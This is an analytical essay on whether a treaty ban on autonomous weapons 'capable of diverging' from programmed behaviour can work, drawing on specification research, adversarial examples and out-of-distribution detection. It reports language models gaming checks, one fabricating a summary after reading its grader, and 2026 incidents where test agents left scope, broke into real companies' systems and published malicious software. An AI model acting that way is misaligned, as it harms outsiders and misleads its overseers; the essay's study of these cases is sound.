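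Recent evidence suggests that both problems persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Training had not involved choosing between two rewarded objects, yet a simple ranking of objects for each agent predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. The agents had stable preferences that nobody had specified, although the experiments used only toy mazes.

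Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested commercial language models for gaming on eight tasks, each with a loophole. One task was to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and the automatic check tested only whether the answer was in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning gamed the tasks 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Telling models not to exploit the loophole substantially reduced gaming but did not end it.

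The rates vary widely. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the evaluation group METR had earlier found leading models gaming 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 30% on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. Researchers build many of these tests around a tempting loophole, so the figures are poor estimates of how often models cheat in ordinary work. They are still good evidence that a high score on an objective can't establish that a system is doing what people wanted.

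### Specifications, intentions and orders

The written specification is a more promising baseline because outsiders can read it. If the specification requires the drone to strike armoured vehicles and never civilian ones, the tractor strike was a divergence, whatever the bench test shows. If the specification also requires the drone to stay inside its box, leaving it was also a divergence, even if an enemy falsified the satellite signal.

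Both answers depend on how the manufacturer words the specification. If it requires the recogniser to classify 99% of a set of test pictures correctly, a drone that meets this figure conforms, and the tractor is one of the mistakes the figure allows. If it requires the drone to stay within the box "as measured by its own navigation system", a drone with a false satellite position conforms while flying over somebody else's fields. A manufacturer worried about a ban would have good reason to write specifications like these.

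Developers' intentions can fill such gaps. Presumably nobody who built the drone wanted it to attack tractors or leave its box, so both events count as divergences. But a weapon has many developers, and most of them never formed an intention about tarpaulins. An investigator would have to ask what they would have wanted had they thought of it, and after an accident the manufacturer has a strong interest in the answer.

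The fact that a behaviour is surprising does not show that its designers didn't want it, either. Krakovna and colleagues compare a simulated robot arm with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The designers of the robot task wanted a red block stacked on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block over instead. AlphaGo's Move 37 astonished expert players and was pivotal in the game. Both solutions were unexpected but only AlphaGo's was welcome, and the researchers say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. An investigator can't rely on asking the system either, even if it is able to answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. All the models it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and The Next Web's *Every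 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each.

The last candidate is the commander's intention, or the part of it written down as mission parameters. The excursion plainly breaks the limit on area. The tractor strike stays within the limits on area and duration but breaks the limit on target type, at least if "armoured vehicle" means the object on the ground and not whatever scores above 0.9. One advantage of this baseline is that the law of war already places duties on the commander. As a test of the machine, however, it is weak because it changes with every mission. If a commander sets no limits, the drone has nothing to diverge from. And if a commander wanted supply trucks destroyed, a drone whose developers had confined it to tanks would behave as they intended but diverge from the commander's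 intention when it didn't attack the trucks.

### Two incidents from 2026

Two AI companies have published unusually detailed accounts of language models that did things nobody had asked for while working as agents in cybersecurity tests. These systems were not weapons, but the accounts make it possible to try out the baselines on real events.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, the company had given a model the exercise of breaking into a fictional target and retrieving a secret piece of text, known as a flag. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. A configuration error gave the models access anyway, and they entered real systems belonging to outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 also published malicious software in a public library that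 programmers use.

If "programmed" refers to the assignment, the models were programmed to capture a flag, and by Anthropic's account they "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises". They also broke no written limit on where to look, because none of the prompts listed the systems in scope. The sentence about internet access falsely described the models' environment, although a lawyer could fairly argue that it implied a limit. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but took it to be part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional one. This is rather like the drone's mistake, since both systems applied a label in their orders to the wrong thing.

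The same conduct departed seriously from what the developer intended. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic had full access to the records and still changed its mind within weeks about what kind of failure this was, and a treaty inspector would have much less information.

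A fourth model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, since the model usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. This model was the one that diverged from its assignment, because it gave up on the flag. A rule against any departure from orders would therefore count its decision to stop, the best decision in the whole affair, as a violation.

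The written baseline works better in the other case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only one route to each flag, through a particular software flaw, and warned that any other approach would fail. About 700 agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, which included the words "we've diverged", an accurate description if the instructions are the baseline.

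If the training objective defines the programmed behaviour, it is less clear whether the agents diverged from it. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. This may have made the agents more likely to cheat in the test, and in that sense they were doing what their training had encouraged. But the break-in gained them nothing, because many already had their flags and OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. The agents had read about a stricter version of the scorer and were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist.

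Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. If an agent cannot reach the flag by permitted means, it can obey the restriction only by failing the task. People would want it to stop and report the problem, and OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for doing so.

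Under the first baseline, neither company's models diverged. Nothing in either account suggests that a model computed anything other than what its parameters dictated.

### Whether a detailed specification would settle it

The strongest defence of the divergence rule is that these difficulties come from careless drafting, and the OpenAI case supports it. A treaty could define programmed behaviour as the behaviour set out in a specification, and require the manufacturer to deposit that document with the government before the weapon enters service, so that nobody could rewrite the baseline after an accident. The document could forbid the evasions described above, for instance by requiring the drone to stay within 50 metres of its box as measured from the ground, even when satellite signals are false. If Anthropic's prompts had listed the permitted systems, there would have been much less to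 argue about.

This defence succeeds for the box. A specification is complete if it determines which actions are acceptable in every situation the system may encounter. The box's specification is complete because four numbers determine whether any position on a map is inside the permitted area.

A complete specification of "recognise a tank", however, would have to sort every possible picture into tanks and other things. Even a modest black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points, with 256 shades of grey, can take so many forms that the number of them has about 2.4 million digits. Describing a tank as a tracked, armoured vehicle with a gun in a turret doesn't sort them, because somebody or something must still recognise tracks and a turret in the picture. A complete specification would need a rule for doing this in numbers, and engineers turned to training because nobody could write that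 rule.

Adding detail helps only with cases that somebody has foreseen. The manufacturer can exclude tractors, then tractors under tarpaulins, then the armoured vans that carry cash for banks. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily designers miss a condition even in the task with two blocks, where a fuller specification would also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one. Designers are more likely to miss conditions for a battlefield, which contains far more objects.

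A defender can answer that the specification should refer to the object rather than the picture, and require the drone to strike only things that really are tanks. People could apply this standard after a strike by inspecting the wreckage, and they would agree except in a few borderline cases, such as a tank in a museum. The standard works well for judging the tractor strike. But a camera doesn't always capture enough to tell objects apart. A tank under a tarpaulin and a tractor with a long attachment can produce nearly the same picture, and no recogniser working from that picture alone can be right about both every time. Any drone that relies on such a recogniser is therefore capable of diverging from this specification, however good its training.

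The manufacturer could instead specify an error rate, such as no more than one false alarm for every 10,000 civilian vehicles. A learned system might meet that standard, and engineers could look for evidence of this in tests before use. But an error rate describes many decisions in stated conditions. A single strike, such as the one that destroyed the tractor, can't show that the drone departed from the rate, because it could be one of the errors the rate allows.

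Soldiers also work without a complete definition of a tank, but a court can still judge a gunner who fired on a tractor by asking whether he took feasible precautions and acted reasonably on what he could see. The divergence rule replaces that judgement about conduct with a comparison between what the drone did and a written specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for the part of the drone that decides what to attack.

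## What it means to be capable of diverging

Suppose negotiators agree that a weapon diverges when it departs from its written specification, and that the tank-hunting drone's specification requires it to strike only armoured vehicles, stay within 50 metres of its box and stop searching after 30 minutes. The rule would still cover any weapon *capable* of diverging, whether or not it ever does. Depending on how lawyers read "capable", the rule would ban either almost every autonomous weapon or only the unreliable ones.

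### Four things people confuse with divergence

A weapon can be unpredictable without diverging. If the drone's box contains six enemy tanks and the drone strikes one of them in the 17th minute, it has met its specification in full, yet the commander could not have predicted which tank it would strike or when. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable in this sense. The ICRC notes that their users do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off a strike. The GGE on LAWS description implies the same, because the user of a weapon that selects its own target does not know which target it will select. A weapon can also diverge predictably, like a drone with a compass error that takes it 80 metres past the eastern edge of its box on every flight.

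Adaptation is also different from divergence. An autopilot that estimates a crosswind and corrects its steering is adapting in flight, and this keeps the drone in its box, as everyone expected. The drone that struck the tractor had frozen parameters and did not adapt.

In a malfunction, something breaks. The drone can malfunction and still conform to its specification, as it does if the camera fails and the hand-written code lands it with its warhead disarmed, which the specification requires after a camera failure. The engineers who examined the tractor strike found nothing broken.

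The last of the four is lawful error. Suppose the drone destroys an armoured troop carrier that the enemy gave to its medics the night before, and they had not yet painted a red cross on it. The law of war protects medical vehicles, but the ICRC explains that commanders must base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who had no sign of the change and no reason to expect it has probably broken no law. The drone struck an armoured vehicle, as specified, and a pilot looking at the same vehicle would have made the same mistake.

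A drafter who is worried about one of these things can address it directly, without using the word "diverging". For example, limits on area and duration reduce unpredictability, and freezing the system's parameters prevents it from learning in flight.

### Four readings of "capable"

| Reading | A weapon is capable of diverging if | What the rule would then ban |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | there is any situation in which it would depart from its specification | Nearly all autonomous weapons, including those with only hand-written software |
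| Hostile input | an enemy who controls what reaches its sensors could make it depart | Weapons with learned recognisers of the present kind, and many that navigate by satellite |
| Foreseeable use | it might depart in conditions its user should expect | Most weapons with learned recognisers, wherever civilian objects are likely to be present |
| Stated rate | it departs more often than a fixed rate in fixed conditions | Weapons that fail more often than the rate allows |

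On the most literal reading, a weapon is capable of diverging if any departure from its programmed behaviour is logically possible, however unlikely. The argument that this reading bans too much adds two premises, that every weapon with complex software has at least one possible departure and that the rule makes no exception for rare or harmless ones. If both are true, the rule read this way bans every autonomous weapon with complex software, whether people wrote that software by hand or fitted it to data.

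The second premise needs the most support. The ship's gun described earlier provides some, even though its firing rule is a single line of code. If its specification allows it to fire only at missiles, the gun can diverge, because a friendly fighter flying low towards the ship at 260 metres a second also satisfies the rule. The gun can still diverge if the specification is rewritten to match the code, because radiation occasionally flips a single bit in a computer's memory. The threshold of 250 is stored as the binary number 11111010. If the leading 1 flips to 0, the threshold becomes 122, and the gun will fire on a passing turboprop airliner, which the specification does not allow.

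Engineers have proved mathematically that some programs meet their specifications, so the second premise is not true of all software. But these programs are mostly small, and the proofs assume that the hardware works. Error-correcting memory makes a flipped bit much less likely to matter, but that makes no difference under a reading of "capable" that ignores likelihood.

The US Federal Communications Commission has read a law in a very similar way. US law restricts marketing calls from autodialers, which it defines by their "capacity" to dial random or sequential numbers. The Commission took this to include devices that somebody could modify to do so. A federal appeals court rejected that interpretation in 2018. According to Ropes & Gray's *D.C. Circuit Rolls Back the FCC's Expansive Order Targeting Telephone Marketing* (2018), the court objected to its "eye-popping sweep", since it would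 cover conventional smartphones and make nearly every American a potential violator.

Some supporters of the divergence rule may welcome a ban on nearly all autonomous weapons. That position is coherent, but a treaty could state such a ban directly, and then nobody would need to establish whether a particular weapon can diverge.

### Rice's theorem

One way to rescue the literal reading would be to inspect each weapon's software and ban only the programs that can depart from their specifications. Computer scientists sometimes reply that Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis, makes this impossible. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program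 has it.

The proof starts by assuming that a checker can determine, for any program, whether it ever issues a command to leave the box. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that first runs A on i and, if A finishes, issues the forbidden command. The new program breaks the specification exactly when A finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

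*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to conclude that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs for a Turing-complete system, meaning one that could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Engineers may still be able to prove things about a particular program, because the result concerns arbitrary programs. The result also does not apply to properties of a program's description. The paper's example is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Whether a drone's parameters are the same at landing as at take-off is a similar question.

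The drone's recogniser also falls outside the theorem because it is finite. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so if its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs. For the modest black-and-white picture described earlier, L is 8 million, and no computer could try every input. Cleverer methods group inputs that the network treats alike, but they are not guaranteed to be fast enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result that checking this sort of property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. It adds that particular restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

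Melo and colleagues recommend building systems so that a proof is possible from the start. A network that runs in a loop, as it does inside an agent, may no longer be guaranteed to finish, but a fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee. The drone's 30-minute clock could have the same effect. They also suggest a filter that replaces any output that breaks the specification with a harmless one. This is feasible for the box, at least while the drone's position reading is accurate, because a few lines of code can block a turn that would take it over the edge. It is not feasible for the target type, because the filter would need a written rule for recognising a tank.

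Rice's theorem is therefore a weak objection to a divergence test for this drone. The missing written rule is a more serious one.

### What an enemy can do to a recogniser

The hostile-input reading is less extreme, since it requires somebody to be able to cause the departure. Learned recognisers do badly under it because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to change a model's output. Researchers described them in 2014, and the basic method is training in reverse. The engineers changed the parameters θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes the picture x to make the loss large, by looking for a pattern δ that solves

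maximise loss(f(x + δ; θ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

Here y is the correct label and ε limits how far the attacker may shift each number in the picture. Researchers often set ε at 4/255, which is about 1.6% of the range from black to white. A person usually sees no difference between the two pictures, but the recogniser may classify them differently and with high confidence.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacked pictures during training and fit the parameters to those as well. It helps considerably, but even the best defended models are far from immune. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models defended this way. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, correctly labelled 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones, with ε at 8/255. The best undefended model scored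 99.5% on ordinary pictures. On average, defended models were between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than comparable undefended ones, depending on the test. A weapon maker who adds the defence may therefore get more mistakes when nobody is attacking.

Scores are lower on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studied four of the strongest defended models. The best correctly classified 79.7% of ordinary pictures and 62.3% of attacked ones at 4/255.

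The same researchers tested whether defended models draw the line between categories where people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the models confidently disagreed, for example over whether an image showed a race car or a military plane, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images optimised to make a given model disagree with another, that model matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. Because the images were made to provoke disagreement, these figures are not error rates for ordinary use, but they show that a model can resist small changes and still sort objects very differently from the people who wrote its specification.

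Attacking a detector is harder in the field than in these benchmarks, where the attacks alter the image after the camera has taken it. A soldier would have to print a pattern, attach it to a vehicle and hope that it still works at different distances and viewing angles and in different weather. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns against a detector whose parameters they knew in full. Patterned strips around the car worked best in digital tests. Outdoors, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better, reducing the detector's confidence to roughly a fifth to a third of its normal level.

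Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) had less success in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, where printed decals had no detectable effect in the physical trial. The trial was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate their simulation had predicted, because it showed only that the true rate was probably below 13.3%. They cite earlier physical tests with mixed results. Printed patterns are therefore a real but uncertain threat to an overhead recogniser. The attacks in both studies were also meant to hide vehicles, so a successful one would make a drone miss its owner's intended target, such as a tank, rather than attack a farmer.

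Under the hostile-input reading, one successful attack is enough to show that a system can diverge, so the size of the threat hardly matters. No defended model in these studies comes close to resisting every attack, so the rule would ban the drone. It would also ban much hand-written software, since an enemy who falsifies a satellite position can lead an ordinary navigation program out of its permitted area. People can be deceived too, and armies have fooled human gunners with wooden tanks for a century. A drafter could therefore limit the reading to alterations that would not deceive a person. That would spare most older weapons, but it would turn the rule into a ban on current recognition systems that use machine learning.

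### Foreseeable use and stated rates

The foreseeable-use reading is closest to existing law, which assesses whether a weapon is indiscriminate in the normal or expected circumstances of its use. On this reading, a reviewer could ignore attacks that need access to the drone's internal picture data and concentrate on tractors, tarpaulins, smoke and false satellite signals. Some hostile acts belong on that list, since the ICRC counts spoofing and deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

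The answer then depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself, as it does under the rolling text's ban on unpredictable effects, so a laboratory inspection cannot settle it. The reading also keeps the word "might", which sets a very demanding standard for a weapon that armies use many times.

Let p be the chance that the drone strikes something its specification protects in one engagement, and let n be the number of engagements. If the engagements are independent, the chance of at least one such strike is

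1 − (1 − p)^n

If a drone has a p = 1/1,000 chance of a wrongful strike in each engagement, its chance of at least one in n = 1,000 engagements is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If p is one in a million, the chance is only 0.1% over 1,000 engagements, but about 63% over a million. For any fixed p above zero, the chance approaches certainty as n grows. So if a system counts as capable of a wrongful strike whenever one is possible in expected conditions, almost any learned recogniser that operates near civilian objects meets that test.

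The assumption that the drones fail independently is doubtful, because all copies have the same parameters, so a picture that fools one will fool them all. At the opposite extreme, suppose that 1,000 drones all meet the same scene, and that one scene in 1,000 fools them. The chance of at least one wrongful strike falls from 63% to 0.1%, but if one drone strikes wrongly, all 1,000 do. The expected number of wrongful strikes is one in both cases. A rule based only on whether a failure is possible would treat the two cases alike, though a commander would probably regard them very differently.

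The stated-rate reading replaces "might" with a number. The rule would then ban, for example, a drone that wrongly strikes more than once in 1,000 engagements under listed conditions. Such a standard could separate careful manufacturers from careless ones. Negotiators would have to choose the unit as well as the number, since one error per 1,000 engagements is a very different standard from one per 1,000 civilian vehicles seen. They would also have to find out how many trials it takes to show that a weapon meets the rate.

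The stated-rate reading is the most workable of the four, but it has little to do with the original rule. It is a reliability standard that permits divergence up to a limit. States would have to put in writing how many wrongful strikes they will accept, and many people supported the divergence rule because it seemed to avoid this.

### Leaving the word to reviewers and courts

Lawyers may find this analysis too literal. Statutes contain many open-ended words, and legislators rely on officials and judges to narrow them as cases arise. On this view, a treaty could use the word "capable", everyone would understand that it does not mean logical possibility, and practice would settle its meaning more exactly.

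Courts can reject absurd readings, as the autodialer case shows, but they are less reliable at supplying good ones. The National Law Review noted that the judges who rejected the Commission's interpretation of "capacity" did not define the term themselves, so companies learned that smartphones were outside the definition but not where its limit was.

British firearms law gives a longer record. The Firearms Act 1968 defined a firearm as a "lethal barrelled weapon" without making clear what "lethal" meant. Judges had already interpreted the word in two ways under earlier law. The Law Commission's *Firearms Law Summary of scoping consultation paper* describes one case decided on whether the weapon could inflict harm, and another on whether it could cause an injury from which someone could die. A later court adopted the test based on death. Even so, the UK government's *Factsheet 16a Firearms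 law commission* listed continuing problems, including heavy reliance on expert witnesses and doubt about some air weapons. The government's solution was to define a weapon as lethal if it can fire a projectile with more than 1 joule of energy at the muzzle. The Law Commission's *Firearms* page records that the Policing and Crime Act 2017 put the Commission's recommendations into law. Even with courts, police laboratories and a steady supply of cases, Britain took almost half a century after the 1968 Act to define "lethal" by a measurement.

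A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have none of these institutions. Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, so one reviewer's reasoning does not become a precedent for the next. There is little related law to draw on, because binding international standards specific to these weapons hardly exist, as bdnews24 (2026) reported. The ICRC also observes that states already disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules.

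The best reply is that the law of war has long managed with "feasible" and "excessive", usually without a court. Military manuals explain these words, officers learn them, and tribunals occasionally apply them after a war. But those words govern what commanders do, and outsiders can often learn something about that from ruins, witnesses and orders. "Capable of diverging" describes a weapon that may still be in a warehouse, and the relevant parameters and test records belong to the state under suspicion. After the tractor strike, an outsider could show that the drone was capable of a wrongful strike in the literal sense. The government that owns the drone could reply that "capable" refers to a rate, that one strike doesn't establish a rate, and that its trial data are secret. It could then apply the literal sense to a rival's drone, and no court or inspectorate would have the authority to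 make it use one meaning for both.

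## Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs can show divergence

The drone's records may not show whether it had left its programmed behaviour when it struck the tractor. Engineers can add software that raises an alarm when a picture is unlike those used in training, which researchers call an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A lawyer could present an alarm logged just before the dive as proof that the drone had left its programmed behaviour, and the drone's owner could present the lack of an alarm as proof that it had not. Both arguments assume that a drone breaks its specification when its inputs are unfamiliar and keeps to it when they are familiar, which is often false.

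### From a picture to an alarm

In the usual design, described in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the detector computes a number S(x) for each picture x, which should be higher the less x resembles the training data. Engineers choose a threshold λ in advance, and the detector raises an alarm if S(x) is at least λ. Otherwise, the recogniser's answer stands.

The difficult part is finding a good S. Suppose that the recogniser sorts vehicles into several classes, such as tank, lorry and tractor, instead of giving a single score. Its last layer produces one number z_k for each class k, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

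p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest score uses the recogniser's confidence, meaning its highest probability:

S(x) = 1 − max_k p_k

The energy score uses the same outputs but skips the conversion into probabilities:

S(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Two pictures can have the same highest probability but different energies. If the outputs for three classes are 10, 5 and 5 for one picture and 5, 0 and 0 for another, the highest probability is 98.7% for both, because only the differences between the outputs matter. The energy is about −10 for the first picture and −5 for the second, so the second is less familiar by this score.

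Other scores use an earlier stage of the calculation. Before the final outputs, the network reduces each picture to a list of numbers called features, h(x). Engineers record the average features μ_k of each class in training and measure how far a new picture is from the nearest average:

S(x) = min_k (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix C describes how the features vary within classes, so the same gap counts for less in directions where the training pictures differ a lot. A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to the closest training pictures.

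The confidence score works particularly poorly for the tank-hunting drone, which dives only if its single score passes 0.9. Any picture that starts a dive therefore has an S below 0.1. The tractor scored 0.94, so its S was 0.06. A threshold of 0.05 would have flagged the tractor, but also every real tank that scored between 0.9 and 0.95.

### What the percentages mean

Researchers usually report two figures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture has a higher S than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a buyer can't work out from it how many alarms to expect.

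The other figure is the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, and its meaning depends on which pictures count as "positive". Zhang and colleagues count the unfamiliar ones. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar pictures, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar pictures that it also flags. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count the familiar ones. Their threshold accepts 95% of familiar pictures, and FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector also accepts. An FPR@95 of 30% therefore means that the detector wrongly flags 30% of familiar pictures under the first convention, but misses 30% of unfamiliar ones under the second. If a weapons contract gave the number without the convention, the buyer would not know which kind of error it measured.

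### Far and near inputs

The first *OpenOOD* (2022) put 35 methods into one framework and divided unfamiliar pictures into two groups. Near pictures show new kinds of object but otherwise resemble the training data, while far pictures also differ obviously in style. Zhang and colleagues' larger version used a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs are so varied that the researchers divided the test sets by how hard their pictures were to detect as unfamiliar, so "near" in these results partly means "hard to detect".

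| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False alarms on familiar pictures when catching 95% of far ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% | 51% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 63% |

The last column comes from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). Its far AUROC figures for these scores are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so it presumably follows their convention. Even on the easier pictures, a drone using the energy score would raise a false alarm on more than a third of ordinary frames to catch 95% of strange ones. A nearest-neighbour score reached 90.2% AUROC on far pictures and 71.1% on near ones. No method in the comparison was best on every test.

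Newer networks and scores are much better at detecting pictures far from the training data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on a strong recent network and reported the best result for each of several test sets, counting familiar pictures as positive. The network failed to flag as unfamiliar only 1.2% of a set of plant pictures, but 16.9% of a hand-checked set of pictures nearer the training data and 65.0% of the researchers' own new set.

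They built that set from 655 pictures that ImageNet's makers had put in one of its 1,000 categories, although the things shown belonged in none of them. For example, the makers had labelled a fish called a Denison barb as an electric ray. Because people had mislabelled these pictures, they are harder than most of what a camera would capture. But they are a fair test for a weapon that must not confuse a half-covered tractor with a tank, since a person might make the same mistake.

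Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures with text and can compare a picture with any written name. Given a list of names outside the known categories, the detector flags pictures that match those names too well. The researchers used a language model to generate 20 names closely related to each ImageNet category, about 19,600 in all, but the best vision-language model still missed 51% of the new set. When they instead supplied the correct names of the 522 things in the test pictures, the average miss rate across eight models fell to 13.8%, and the best model missed 6.0%.

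So these models can usually tell the objects apart once somebody has named them. If the drone's manufacturer put "tractor under a tarpaulin" on the list, the model might well detect one, but the list, like a detailed specification, covers only the cases somebody has foreseen.

The choice of method also matters. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 million images, tested two detection scores on the same type of network. Both did well on pictures extremely different from the training images, with AUROCs of nearly 100% and 98%, but on pictures closer to the training images they reached 91% and 62%. A reviewer told only that a drone has an OOD detector would therefore know very little about how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

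### Pictures from above

Results on everyday photographs may not carry over to pictures taken by satellites, aircraft and radar. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested nine detectors based on CLIP, a vision-language model. On the usual easy benchmarks, AUROC was between 90% and 95%. For satellite pictures, they randomly chose 31 kinds of building and land use as familiar and treated another 31 as unfamiliar. AUROC fell to between 51% and 56%, little better than guessing. The models also named only 20% to 40% of the familiar sites correctly, so a network built for satellite pictures would probably do better.

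In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) used radar images of ten types of vehicle, most of them military. They trained a network on five types and treated the other five as unknowns. The confidence score separated the two groups fairly well, but did much worse when they swapped the groups. They warn that the right threshold depends on the number and type of unknown vehicles, which nobody can know before a battle. Their own method is meant to reduce this sensitivity, but a good result against one set of unknown vehicles is still weak evidence of how well detection will work against another.

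### Whether a better detector could remove the problem

Theory gives some reason to doubt that engineers will ever have a detector that works everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Let A(D) be the detector that an algorithm produces from a set D of n familiar examples, and let R be a detector's average error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The task is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

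E[R(A(D)) − min_h R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) shrinking to 0 as n grows

Here min_h R(h) is the lowest error that any available detector h can achieve. The same bound ε(n) must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the algorithm might face.

Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this if the combinations include ones in which familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. In some settings it is impossible even without overlap. This is roughly because a picture unlike anything in D could be a rare familiar case that the engineers did not collect, or it could be unfamiliar. The algorithm receives the same D either way, so it produces the same detector, which must be wrong in one of the two cases.

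The researchers also found conditions under which learning is possible, including image tasks where unfamiliar pictures clearly differ in both content and style. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that an algorithm can learn to detect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar data if a gap of at least some fixed size always separates them, though no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every case. Such a number exists if the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size. They proved that without a gap or some other regularity, keeping the two kinds of data from overlapping isn't enough to make the difference learnable.

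These theorems rule out a general guarantee, though a particular detector may still work well in a particular setting. They make it doubtful that a detector would flag the tractor as unfamiliar, since its picture may be almost identical to one of a tank under a tarpaulin.

Li and colleagues object more directly that the common scores measure the wrong thing. A confidence score measures whether a network is unsure which of its known labels to apply, and a distance score measures whether a picture's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the picture came from outside the training data. A network that learned only to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has features that separate dogs from cats.

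Their experiments show both kinds of error. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. The opposite error occurred with ordinary ImageNet pictures that contain several objects. The network had low confidence in any one label for these familiar pictures, so confidence-type scores separated them from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks, a threshold on such scores that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

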